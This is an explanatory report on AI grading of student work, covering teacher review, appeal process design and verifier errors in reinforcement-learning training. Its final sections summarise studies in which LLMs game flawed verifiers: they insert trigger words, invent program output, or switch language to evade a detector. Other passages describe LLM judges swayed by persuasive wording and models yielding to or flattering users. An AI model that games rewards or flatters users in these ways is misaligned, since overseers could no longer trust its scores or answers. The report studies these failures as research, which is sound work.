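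That last result might suggest that teachers will make good reviewers, because many say they distrust AI grades. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading platform with their classes. Many valued the platform's written comments but not its scores. One teacher made an assignment worth 10 points, but the AI marked some students out of 20. Another complained that it "took points off for things not in the rubric". The teachers stressed that a person should check the results.

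The AI nevertheless scored a median of 92.2% of submissions. This doesn't show that teachers deferred to it, because the pilot had asked them to try the platform and students could also start the AI grading. The study provides good evidence of what teachers thought but very little about how well they checked the AI's scores, because it didn't measure how often they changed one.

The Greek experiment is more useful here because the same teachers reviewed a mark and gave their opinions of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their belief that AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03, and their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03. As a group they were sceptical of AI grading, yet they corrected less of a harsh error when it came from an AI.

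These findings are compatible. Survey respondents judge AI grading in general, while a reviewer judges one particular mark, and that mark can influence even a reviewer who disapproves of the system. Whether distrust leads a reviewer to question a mark also depends on the reason for the distrust. About three-quarters of the Greek teachers who wrote down reservations were worried about moral or ethical blind spots, such as a failure to consider illness or a difficult home life, and only a quarter mentioned technical limits. One teacher complained that AI lacks "emotional flexibility" but called it "fair and accurate in science subjects". A teacher who thinks AI is cold but accurate has little reason to question its count of correct answers, and might take a harsh mark as a sign of rigour.

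A school therefore can't judge its reviewers by how sceptical they sound, and it shouldn't assume that its keenest users of AI are the best people to check it. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect only on teachers who rated their own technological skills highly. A school could test its reviewers by including some marks that it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct.

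### Why checking is harder than it looks

In the working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson warns that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves. The risk is greatest when most of the material is correct and the process lets the checker skip the thinking the original task required.

The history essay shows how this could happen. A marker who starts from scratch has to follow the essay's argument about credit to decide what mark it deserves. But a reviewer who sees a machine's mark of 3 out of 6 with the comment "no religious cause discussed" can skim the essay, confirm that it never mentions religion, and approve the mark without considering whether a shortage of credit could explain the war.

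Time pressure makes such shortcuts more likely. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or looking for points that the AI had awarded unjustly. But a reviewer who looks only for undeserved points will miss sound answers that received no points.

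### Marking in parallel

Williamson describes parallel marking as one remedy. A person and an AI mark the same answer separately, and someone reviews the answer if their marks differ by more than a set amount. The human marker never sees the AI's mark, so it can't anchor their judgment, and they have to do all the thinking themselves. If a historian gives the credit essay 5 and the AI gives it 3, the disagreement is visible. If the historian had started from the AI's 3, they might have changed it to 4 or left it alone.

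Parallel marking fails if the historian follows the rubric strictly and also gives the essay a 3, because then nobody looks at it again. If the marks differ, a reviewer has a difficult decision to make, and Williamson says this person must be confident in weighing the merits and likely risks of both marks. A reviewer who knows which mark came from the AI might still defer to it, as the Greek teachers did, unless the board uses blind review and hides both marks.

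The main objection to parallel marking is that a person still has to mark every answer. Williamson sees no efficiency gain in a full human review and finds that parallel marking would also significantly reduce the efficiency of using AI. Suppose an exam has 1,000 essays, each takes 12 minutes to read and mark properly, and 15% need another reading because two marks differ.

| Arrangement | Hours of human work |
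|---|---|
| One person marks every essay | 200 |
| AI marks, and a person properly reviews every essay | about 200 |
| AI and one person mark in parallel | 230 |
| Two people mark every essay independently | 430 |
| AI marks, and a person spends one minute on each essay | 17 |
| AI marks, and a person properly marks a tenth of the essays | 20 |

For an exam that normally has one marker per essay, a proper review saves no work and parallel marking adds some. But if an exam already has two independent markers, replacing one with an AI cuts the human work almost in half, and a person still reads every essay. The GRE already pairs a human with e-rater in this way. So Williamson's objection is strongest for single-marked exams, and parallel marking may be worthwhile for exams that would otherwise pay two people.

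The large savings are in the last two rows, where nobody properly reads most of the essays. A board that advertises both those savings and careful human review of every grade is almost certainly exaggerating one of them.

### Choosing which answers to review

A board could try to keep most of the savings by sending people only the answers that the AI is likely to have marked wrongly. An inexpensive way to find these is to have several AI models mark each answer and pick out the answers on which they disagree most. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that this works well for structured questions with one right answer, but gains little over picking answers at random for work that needs a graded or overall judgement. The paper concludes that people must either mark all such work or check the marks afterwards.

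This is a serious problem for open-ended exams, because targeted review is the most attractive compromise between cost and thoroughness. It probably fails partly because models can make the same mistake. If they all wrongly reject the explanation for giving credit, their agreement makes the mark look reliable.

Williamson raises a different problem with checking a random sample. If a board finds an inappropriate AI mark in the sample and can't explain it, people might have to re-mark every answer, which would eliminate the savings. If the board can explain the mistake, it could have only the affected answers re-marked, but those students would in practice face slightly different criteria from everyone else.

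Using AI to save money on marking could also make later reviews worse. Many examiners in England are practising teachers, and Williamson warns that replacing them with AI could reduce the expertise available in the education system. An exam board would then have fewer experienced people to review disputed machine grades, unless it paid teachers to keep marking work that the AI could mark.

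## How an appeal process is designed, step by step

Suppose the student whose history essay blames a war on a shortage of credit is called Leila. An LLM gave her essay 3 marks out of 6, and a panel of historians would give it 5. Her exam board has to decide how she can get the mark corrected, and each step involves a choice with its own drawbacks.

Leila's board has to make some of these choices before the exam. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues for "contestability by design": people affected by automated decisions are properly protected only if designers build in ways to contest those decisions at every stage of a system's life. For the board, this means storing the rubric, the prompt and the LLM's full output for every essay. If it starts keeping records only when the first appeal arrives, it may be unable to explain how Leila got a 3.

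The board also has to decide how precisely to write its appeal rules. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They compare existing systems by whether they use detailed rules or broad standards, and whether they guarantee only a procedure or also a substantive right. "A new examiner will reply within 20 days" is a rule, and "the board will conduct a fair review" is a standard. Leila can enforce the rule more easily, but the standard adapts better to unusual cases. Neither will raise her mark unless she also has a substantive right to credit for a defensible answer, as candidates in German professional exams do.

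### Notice and reasons

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions described contesting a decision as a series of steps. People first need to know about the decision and that they can challenge it. They then need an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

The simplest notice would give Leila only her mark and a link to the appeals page. It would be better to also tell her that an LLM marked her essay and whether an examiner read it. Adding this takes almost no effort, though it will probably prompt more appeals. For US government decisions, CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* cites a constitutional requirement that notice be "reasonably calculated" to inform the people affected. Mentioning AI only deep in an exam handbook would be a poor way to meet that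 standard.

The board could give its reasons as a general comment, such as "the causal analysis lacks depth", or tie them to criteria and passages. For example, it could tell Leila that she got 0 out of 2 for causes because paragraphs two to four discuss credit, which isn't on the list. Specific reasons like these give her something to contest, but an LLM's rationale may not match the marking record, so someone has to check that it does.

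Lyons and her co-authors warn that an organisation can word an explanation so that people are less likely to contest the decision. A comment such as "lacks depth" may have that effect even if nobody intended it. They also doubt that counterfactual explanations, such as "a paragraph on religion would have raised the mark to 5", give people enough information to contest a decision in court.

### Access to the essay and the marking record

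An explanation is of limited use to Leila if she can't check it, and she can hardly argue about paragraph three without a copy of it. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73, for example, may understand the decision but can't verify the score or produce evidence against it (Stewart, 2026). Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people who litigated without access to the evidence almost never succeeded. But people with strong cases may also find it easier to get access, so the result doesn't show how many more people would have won with access.

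A candidate who appeals needs the essay exactly as the LLM received it, in case the upload lost a page, along with the rubric and her mark on each criterion. Releasing the rubric makes the question harder to reuse and helps future candidates write to the criteria. The board may have a better reason to withhold the grading prompt, which could help people game the grader, but the examiner who hears the appeal should see it.

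The record is different if the board ranks essays by pairwise comparison. RM Compare, a company that sells software for this, proposes a two-stage appeal. Staff first check that the work was in the right session, received enough comparisons and got the grade that matches its score. A senior examiner then reads it beside the pieces ranked just above and below it. This could reveal that one erratic judge had too much influence. But if most judges undervalued arguments about credit, the log would show consistent verdicts, and only an alert senior examiner would notice the problem.

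### Grounds and the appeal form

A board that accepts only procedural complaints will hear few appeals, but it will turn Leila away because the LLM followed the rubric correctly. If the board rescores any essay on request, she gets a second marking, but the new marker won't know what to look for. She needs to be able to appeal on the specific ground that the rubric left out a defensible answer, though a subject expert then has to consider each such claim.

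The form can help Leila make the claim. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that many social media users don't know what to write in an appeal, and that researchers therefore recommend a structured form. Leila's form could ask which criterion she disputes, which passage deserves credit, and why a historian would accept the argument.

Even a well-designed appeal may not make students feel fairly treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on content moderation, the removal of posts and accounts that break a platform's rules. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and none of them improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or made them feel more in control.

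Atreja and colleagues point out that the cases in that experiment were hypothetical, and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome, which always went against them. The result therefore suggests that writing an appeal doesn't console people who lose anyway, but it is weak evidence about a process that sometimes corrects mistakes. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study with a more favourable result, in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Given these mixed results, a board should judge its appeals by how many wrong marks they correct, and not expect them to make people grateful.

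Participants in the content moderation experiment also used their appeals to question the platform's goals and its use of automation. Leila may similarly object to having an LLM mark her essay at all. An appeal examiner can't settle that objection, but the form could include a space for such comments, and the board could read them when it next reviews its policy.

### Fee and deadline

Suppose the board charges a fee F only if the appeal fails, as Texas does. If Leila's chance of success is p and a corrected mark is worth V to her, appealing makes financial sense when:

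p × V > (1 − p) × F, or V > F × (1 − p) / p

If the board charges $50 to appeal and refunds it when the appeal succeeds, a student with a 60% chance of success should appeal only if the corrected mark is worth more than about $33 to her. With a 20% chance, it has to be worth more than $200. The fee therefore screens out weaker cases, as the board intends. But how much money the mark is worth to her depends on what her family can afford, so a poor family may drop a strong case that a rich family would pursue.

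The board could ask for effort instead of money. Atreja and colleagues tested this in a Reddit community of over 29 million users. For four months, they randomly assigned banned users who appealed either to the usual process or to one that also asked about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of those who got the extra questions gave up before the volunteer moderators saw their appeals, but the moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as in the other group.

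This suggests that most of the abandoned appeals would have failed. Some deserving users may still have given up, because the form may have helped some people make a better case while discouraging others. Students are also very different from people banned from a forum. Still, asking Leila to quote a passage and defend it is a better filter than charging her $50, because it gives the examiner something useful. Students who struggle with formal writing will need help doing this.

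A short deadline lets the board settle results before universities fill their places. But Leila can't write a good appeal until she has seen her essay and the reasons for the mark, and she may need time to find a historian who supports her view. The deadline should therefore run from the day she receives the essay and the reasons, even though this will delay some final results.

### Who decides and what they see

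An essay marked by a machine has no original examiner to reconsider it, so the board has to choose a reviewer. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied distinguish internal review, by the organisation that made the decision, from external review by a tribunal, regulator or court. Internal review is quicker and lets the board change the mark itself, while external review is more independent but slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise is to start with internal review but not let the rubric's author alone decide whether the rubric left something out.

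The examiner also needs the right information. *User Appeals*, from TSPA, an association of people who work in online moderation, explains that platforms sometimes make an appeal review as similar as possible to the original review, with little extra information, which keeps the two decisions consistent. Such a review would be nearly useless to Leila, because the new examiner would apply the same rubric without reading her objection. But an examiner who sees the first mark may stay too close to it, as many of the Greek teachers did.

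| What the examiner sees | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and rubric | The first mark can't influence the examiner | The gap in the rubric remains |
| Essay, rubric, objection, first mark and reasons | The examiner can answer Leila's argument | The first mark may anchor the new one |
| Essay, rubric and objection, then the first mark and reasons after the examiner has recorded a mark | The examiner considers the argument without an anchor | Staff must remove the first mark from the objection, and the examiner needs more time |

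The third arrangement seems worth the extra work for disputes about a defensible answer. A board could use the first for students who claim only that the marker was too strict.

### Whether the mark can fall

If an appeal can only raise a mark, appealing carries no risk beyond the fee. This encourages people with good cases, but it also rewards luck. Suppose an essay correctly receives a 3, and a second marker would give it a 2 a quarter of the time, a 3 half the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. If the board keeps the original 3 when the second mark is lower, the average result of an appeal is 3.25. Students whose grades were already correct therefore gain a quarter of a mark on average by appealing.

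Letting marks fall on appeal removes this advantage, but it may deter a student who has just passed and has a good argument. The better rule depends on the grounds for appeal. If the examiner may raise a mark only after finding a specific error, a lucky second reading isn't enough to raise it, so the board can safely promise Leila that her mark won't fall. If the board rescores essays on request without asking for reasons, it has a stronger case for letting marks move both ways.

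### Appeals heard by a machine

An LLM could review every appeal within minutes and at very little cost. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul tried this in a programming course at a Turkish university (*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, 2025). An LLM first graded about 850 papers. When a student objected, the system sent an LLM the question, rubric, answer, first evaluation and objection.

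Of the 185 appeals, 137 (74%) changed the grade, and the average grade across all the appeals rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. The LLM may have corrected many harsh grades, since some students complained of getting no points for partly correct answers, or it may have raised grades just because students objected. The paper reports no independent regrading of the appealed work, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Even so, of the 49 students who answered an end-of-course survey, none expressed confidence in the grading system's fairness, and 43 opposed using it again.

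An AI system that handles appeals should accept sound challenges and reject unfounded ones. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes CAELF, an early system designed to do both. Two LLM "teaching assistants", one inclined to praise and the other to criticise, discuss an essay. An LLM "teacher" then lists their arguments and notes which ones counter which others. A student's challenge starts a new round and can add arguments to the list.

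A program then uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic, to decide which arguments to accept. An acceptable set must meet two conditions. No argument in the set attacks another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A set is complete if it also includes every argument that it defends in this way. CAELF chooses the largest complete set, and the teacher LLM bases the grade on it. Leila's appeal might produce these arguments:

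- A: The essay earns nothing for causes because it names no religious or dynastic cause.
- B: Historians accept a shortage of credit as a cause. (Attacks A)
- C: The essay gives no evidence that credit was short. (Attacks B)
- D: Paragraph three gives interest rates from the years before the war. (Attacks C)

With only the first three arguments, nothing attacks C, so C defeats B and B cannot defeat A. The program accepts A and C, and the mark stands. If Leila adds D, D defeats C, so B is restored and defeats A. The program now accepts B and D, so the refusal of credit no longer has any support.

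The program ensures that the accepted arguments are consistent, but not that they are true. An LLM still determines what counts as an attack. If it recorded "I worked very hard on this essay" as an attack on A, and no other argument attacked that claim, the program would reject A.

Hong and colleagues tested CAELF on 500 essays that people had graded on four criteria, with three levels for each. Another LLM played the student and disputed the grades, whether right or wrong. CAELF ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers compared it with several LLMs working alone, including the larger GPT-4o.

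| Criterion | Correct grades kept: CAELF | Correct grades kept: GPT-4o | Wrong grades fixed: CAELF | Wrong grades fixed: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 80% | 49% | 58% | 42% |
| Evidence | 92% | 48% | 39% | 14% |
| Position | 88% | 62% | 51% | 31% |
| Conclusion | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |

CAELF was much better at keeping correct grades, but there is little evidence that it recognised sound objections. On a three-level scale, a grader that replaced every wrong grade with one of the other two levels at random would fix half of them. The simulated student was also told only to refute the grade, so its objections may have been poor even when the grade was wrong.

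The published figures are also not quite consistent with each other. On the first criterion, 48.4% of CAELF's initial grades were correct. If it kept 80% of those and corrected 58% of the rest, about 68% should have been correct after the challenge, but the paper reports 51%.

The way an objection is presented also affects whether an LLM accepts it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight LLMs multiple-choice questions and then showed them another model's conflicting answer. The LLMs adopted that answer more often when it came as a user's reply than when they judged both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made a challenge more persuasive even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks were more persuasive than formal critiques. A board that uses an LLM for appeals should therefore open a new session instead of letting Leila argue with the LLM that marked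 her essay. It should present the cases for and against credit side by side, without identifying which is the student's.

Newer models seem much less likely to give in to pressure from users. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an older test of whether LLMs give in, using 400 exchanges with a model called Luna. The original method, with GPT-4o as the grader, flagged 93 exchanges as giving in. With Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same answers, it flagged 40. Some of the flagged exchanges were justified corrections of a wrong answer. In others, Luna had kept the correct position, but the grader marked it wrong because its wording differed from the reference, a mistake closely related to the one Leila is contesting. A more careful judge flagged 57 exchanges, and in at least 37 of those Luna still reached the correct conclusion but had, for example, flattered the user or hedged.

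Appeals that make a detailed, plausible but wrong argument will be harder to judge than those that merely insist, and so will appeals that make a sound argument the rubric's author never considered. These may soon replace mere insistence as the main problem. For now, an LLM could reasonably correct grades affected by missing pages or arithmetic errors and organise the papers for other appeals, but a historian should decide whether a shortage of credit can explain the war.

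### Appeals written with AI

Students can also use LLMs to write appeals. *What happens when AI writes the appeal* (Boymal, 2025) describes a polite, detailed email in which a student defended their work against every rubric criterion. Boymal suspects that AI wrote it and worries that students will treat feedback as a technical problem to solve.

AI removes much of the effort of appealing, which helps students who know their subject but struggle to write a formal objection. It also weakens the filter that worked on Reddit, because a chatbot can complete a long form in seconds. A board that relied on effort to limit appeals can expect many more of them.

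For Leila, the greater danger is that a chatbot will fit her appeal to the rubric. If the rubric gives marks for religious causes, the chatbot may falsely claim that her essay "implicitly addresses" religion, which would distract from her real argument that the list of causes is too short. An LLM grader might still accept the claim. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that all 14 LLM judges in its experiments were susceptible to persuasive language and often gave inflated scores to wrong maths solutions.

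Filtering out pushy language wouldn't solve this, because a calm false statement can do as much damage as an emotional one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing misleading explanations for AI judges that assess images and text. The amount of persuasive rhetoric had almost no relationship with how badly an explanation misled the judge. It is safer to make every appeal quote the passages it relies on, extending the rule that Nagl proposes for graders.

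Boymal suggests asking students to explain what they learned as well as why they disagree with the mark. Asking what they learned may be good teaching, but the answer doesn't help an examiner decide whether the mark was wrong, and a chatbot can write that part of the appeal too.

Chatbots may also give poor advice on whether to appeal. In *Check My Work?*, a simulated educational experiment from 2025, five LLMs tended to change their answers to match what the student suggested. If Leila's classmate asks, "My mark is fair, isn't it?", a chatbot with the same tendency may agree and discourage a good appeal.

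### Correcting the mark for everyone

Even a free and simple appeal helps only the people who use it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom chose not to appeal a moderation decision. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. Students with money can buy help with their appeals. A company that runs a private course for Brazil's bar exam says 41% of the appeals filed through its service for one exam succeeded, according to *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). The figure is the company's own and has no comparison group, but it shows there is a market for expert appeals.

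Automatic re-marks near a boundary, such as those in Texas, reach some people who would never appeal, but they don't change the rubric.

Individual appeals can succeed for years without fixing the system that made the mistakes. Lyons and colleagues describe an Australian scheme, now known as robodebt, that automatically matched welfare payments with tax returns and sent people demands for money. A tribunal overturned some debts because of faults in the scheme itself, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure at Facebook, whose software suspended Native American users because it classified surnames such as Brown Eyes as false. Many users appealed, but the software continued to suspend others until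 the community went to the press.

The same could happen with Leila's essay. As Sapkota and Murshed note, simple LLM graders often mark each answer with no memory of earlier decisions. If the board raises her mark to 5 and does nothing else, the LLM will still refuse credit to the next student who makes her argument.

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 students who took the exam blamed the war on a shortage of credit, and 5% of them appeal. The board then corrects two marks and leaves 38 wrong. To correct the rest, it has to change the rubric and find the other essays. It could have people re-mark all 2,000, which would take 400 hours at 12 minutes each, or it could use an LLM to search for essays that discuss credit. If the search finds 90% of the relevant essays and wrongly picks out 2% of the others, examiners have to read about 75 essays, which takes 15 hours. The search would miss about four students,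 who should still be able to appeal after the board announces the change.

After a class-wide correction, an examiner still judges how well each of the 40 students argued the point, so they don't all have to get a 5. Someone other than Leila can also start the correction. Some submissions to the Australian consultation called for class actions, or for letting other people contest a decision on someone's behalf. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* likewise calls for forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A history teacher could file one objection to the rubric for every student who made the argument, and the board would have to decide the question only once.

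A re-mark can't help a student who thought of the credit explanation but left it out because they expected the grader to reject it. The board can help these students only before the exam, by telling candidates that it will award marks for any well-argued cause.

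## How reward models treat correct answers they do not expect

A wrong grade during training changes the AI system that receives it, whereas Leila's mark of 3 out of 6 doesn't change what she believes about the war. In reinforcement learning, developers have an LLM answer many questions, score the answers automatically, and adjust the LLM so that it writes more of what scored well. A grading error can therefore affect what the LLM writes afterwards, and nobody appeals when an answer is rejected.

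Most of these graders work much like the ones that mark exams. Verifiers label each answer correct or incorrect, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or, for code, by running tests. LLM judges apply a rubric. Other reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer.

### How a grade becomes a training signal

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the LLM write several answers to the same question. A verifier gives each answer a score r of 1 or 0, and a program compares that score with the rest of the group:

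A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, A, is the answer's advantage. The update to the LLM's parameters θ adds up a contribution from each of the G answers in the group:

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ A(i) × ∇ log π(y(i))

Here π(y(i)) is the probability that the LLM writes answer i, and ∇ log π(y(i)) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The step size η keeps each change small. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

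Suppose an LLM writes eight answers to a question. Six are correct and conventional, one is correct but takes an approach that the verifier doesn't recognise, and one is wrong. The verifier scores the six conventional answers 1 and the other two 0, so the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Advantage if the verifier accepts the novel answer |
|---|---|---|---|
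| Six conventional correct answers | 1 | +0.577 each | +0.378 each |
| One novel correct answer | 0 | −1.73 | +0.378 |
| One wrong answer | 0 | −1.73 | −2.65 |

The update treats the novel answer the same as the wrong one. It penalizes the novel answer three times as strongly as it reinforces any one conventional answer, because failures are rare in this group. If seven conventional answers had passed and only the novel one had failed, its advantage would have been −2.65. So the better an LLM gets at conventional answers, the more strongly each update penalizes a rejected novel one.

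On a difficult question, the novel answer might be the only correct one of the eight. If the verifier accepts it, its advantage is +2.65, the largest that a group of eight can produce. If the verifier rejects it, all eight score 0, every advantage is zero, and the LLM learns nothing from the question. The training record then looks the same as if all eight answers had been wrong.

### How often verifiers reject correct answers

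Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined about 226,000 answers to maths problems that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected. Two LLMs rechecked them, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers then read 200 of those and agreed with the LLMs on 199.

The paper's abstract says that over 38% of the model's responses were wrongly rejected, but the figure is actually 38.5% of the rejected responses. If a verifier correctly accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and rejects 100, of which 38 are correct, it has wrongly rejected only 4% of the correct answers. In the researchers' own training runs, which give a better idea of the problem, the verifier wrongly rejected about a fifth of all answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, compared with 35% under the LLM check. On the other 15%, the model being trained had solved the problem at least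 once but got no training signal from it.

Whether a correct answer is accepted depends heavily on the verifier. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) reworded correct maths answers using changes guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based verifiers accept on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in maths, but only 35 to 58% in general science. It also describes a verifier that worked without a reference answer and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

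Very few of these rejected answers contained a new idea. Xu and colleagues trace most of the errors to ordinary language, formatting or notation in the answer, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. Most maths verifiers check only the final answer, so a new method that reaches the expected number gets full credit, as it usually does under AQA's mark schemes. The danger in the eight-answer example is greatest where the grader judges the argument itself, as with proofs, essays and legal advice.

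Some verifiers avoid comparison. One counterexample disproves a mathematical claim, and a program can often test directly whether a proposed counterexample works, even if nobody has thought of it before. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such verifiers, written by another LLM. One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 proposed counterexamples, 76 of which the verifiers had rejected, and traced no error to a faulty verifier. Few open-ended tasks allow such a test. No program can check, for example, whether a shortage of credit caused a war.

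### Random errors and the factor J

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Correct answers therefore score 1 − FNR on average and incorrect ones score FPR. The gap between these averages is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a verifier rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.1. J is the difference between these averages, 0.6. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. J scales the training signal, although Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact only if the training program subtracts the group's mean reward without also dividing by the standard deviation.

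In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used J to work out how random errors affect GRPO. If J is positive, correct answers still score better on average, so the LLM keeps improving, but more slowly. With a J of 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the LLM drifts, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. In their experiments with an LLM that wrote Python code, training also switched from improving the LLM to making it worse when J crossed zero.

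Real training runs are limited in length, so slower learning can still mean a worse result. In figures that Gupta and Joshi take from these experiments, training without errors reached a score of 20.8. With J at 0.3, it reached only 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the most reassuring case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight LLM, on short programming problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with a fixed probability, then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with accurate tests.

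Without errors, the LLM scored 89.0 out of 100 on average late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 point of that, though the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% reversed, the average was 2 points lower than without errors, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Reversing single answers is worse because it scrambles the comparison within the group. The best score was 90.0 without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was 89.1 with whole groups reversed and 86.4 with single answers reversed, though the last figure comes from only two runs.

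These results don't settle what happens to the novel answer in the example. Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time the LLM was given a problem, so an answer that lost credit once would probably get it the next time. But a verifier that doesn't recognise an approach will reject it every time. The researchers say their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots of this kind.

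Like kappa, J can hide errors that all fall on a few unusual answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of incorrect answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, and that 2% consists of every correct answer with a novel approach. J is 0.93 overall, but for the novel answers alone, the FNR is 100% and J is 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05. The LLM is then slightly more likely to earn credit for an incorrect answer than for a correct one with a novel approach.

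### Errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when errors follow a pattern. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer's content. An LLM can learn which answers trigger systematic errors, but it can't learn to avoid random ones.

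The researchers trained two LLMs, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on long sums with decimals, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They adjusted the difficulty so that both started at about 20% correct and reached 90% with an accurate verifier. Then they built specific errors into the verifier.

| What the verifier got wrong | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
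| Rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting code | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejected correct answers in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted any answer that contained "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted any answer that contained "python" | Collapsed almost to zero |

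False positives, in which the verifier accepts wrong answers, caused the lasting damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered acceptance, the LLM put it at the start of mostly correct working and gained no further reward by improving. When the trigger was "python", the LLM wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

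To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger were better or worse than the rest of their group before training rewarded them. They averaged the advantages that an accurate verifier would have given those answers. Common triggers led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the LLMs trained with it ended up worse.

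The results on false negatives are the best available evidence that rejecting correct answers need not ruin training. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, nearly all correct answers scored 0 at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

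Ordinary false negatives do hurt results, however. Gupta and Joshi report that the experiments by Xu and colleagues averaged 51.8 with the rule-based verifier and 54.5 after a small LLM reversed some of the wrong rejections.

### Persistent errors in real tests

Egashira and colleagues studied errors they had invented, but widely used tests also contain persistent errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a set of beginners' programming problems whose tests let certain wrong programs pass every time.

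Zhang trained the same small LLM in two ways, with five runs each, on the same 250 problems. Zhang rewarded one version using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a stricter set of about 105 per problem. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance and scored both versions on 292 other problems with stricter tests.

The version with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the version with strict tests. On the other problems, it did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The extra reward therefore mostly did not reflect real improvement, but it did little measurable harm.

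This is probably because the LLM didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. About the same share of rewarded programs were wrong at the start and end of training, and the LLM already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. Zhang found a similar pattern in two other small LLMs. But all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps in the main experiment, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

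Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones, and could confirm that only 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the strict tests, some of which rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. Replacing a lenient verifier with a strict one can therefore mean accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more correct ones, and a developer who assumes the strict verifier is always right won't notice the new errors.

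### A rejected format is not a rejected idea

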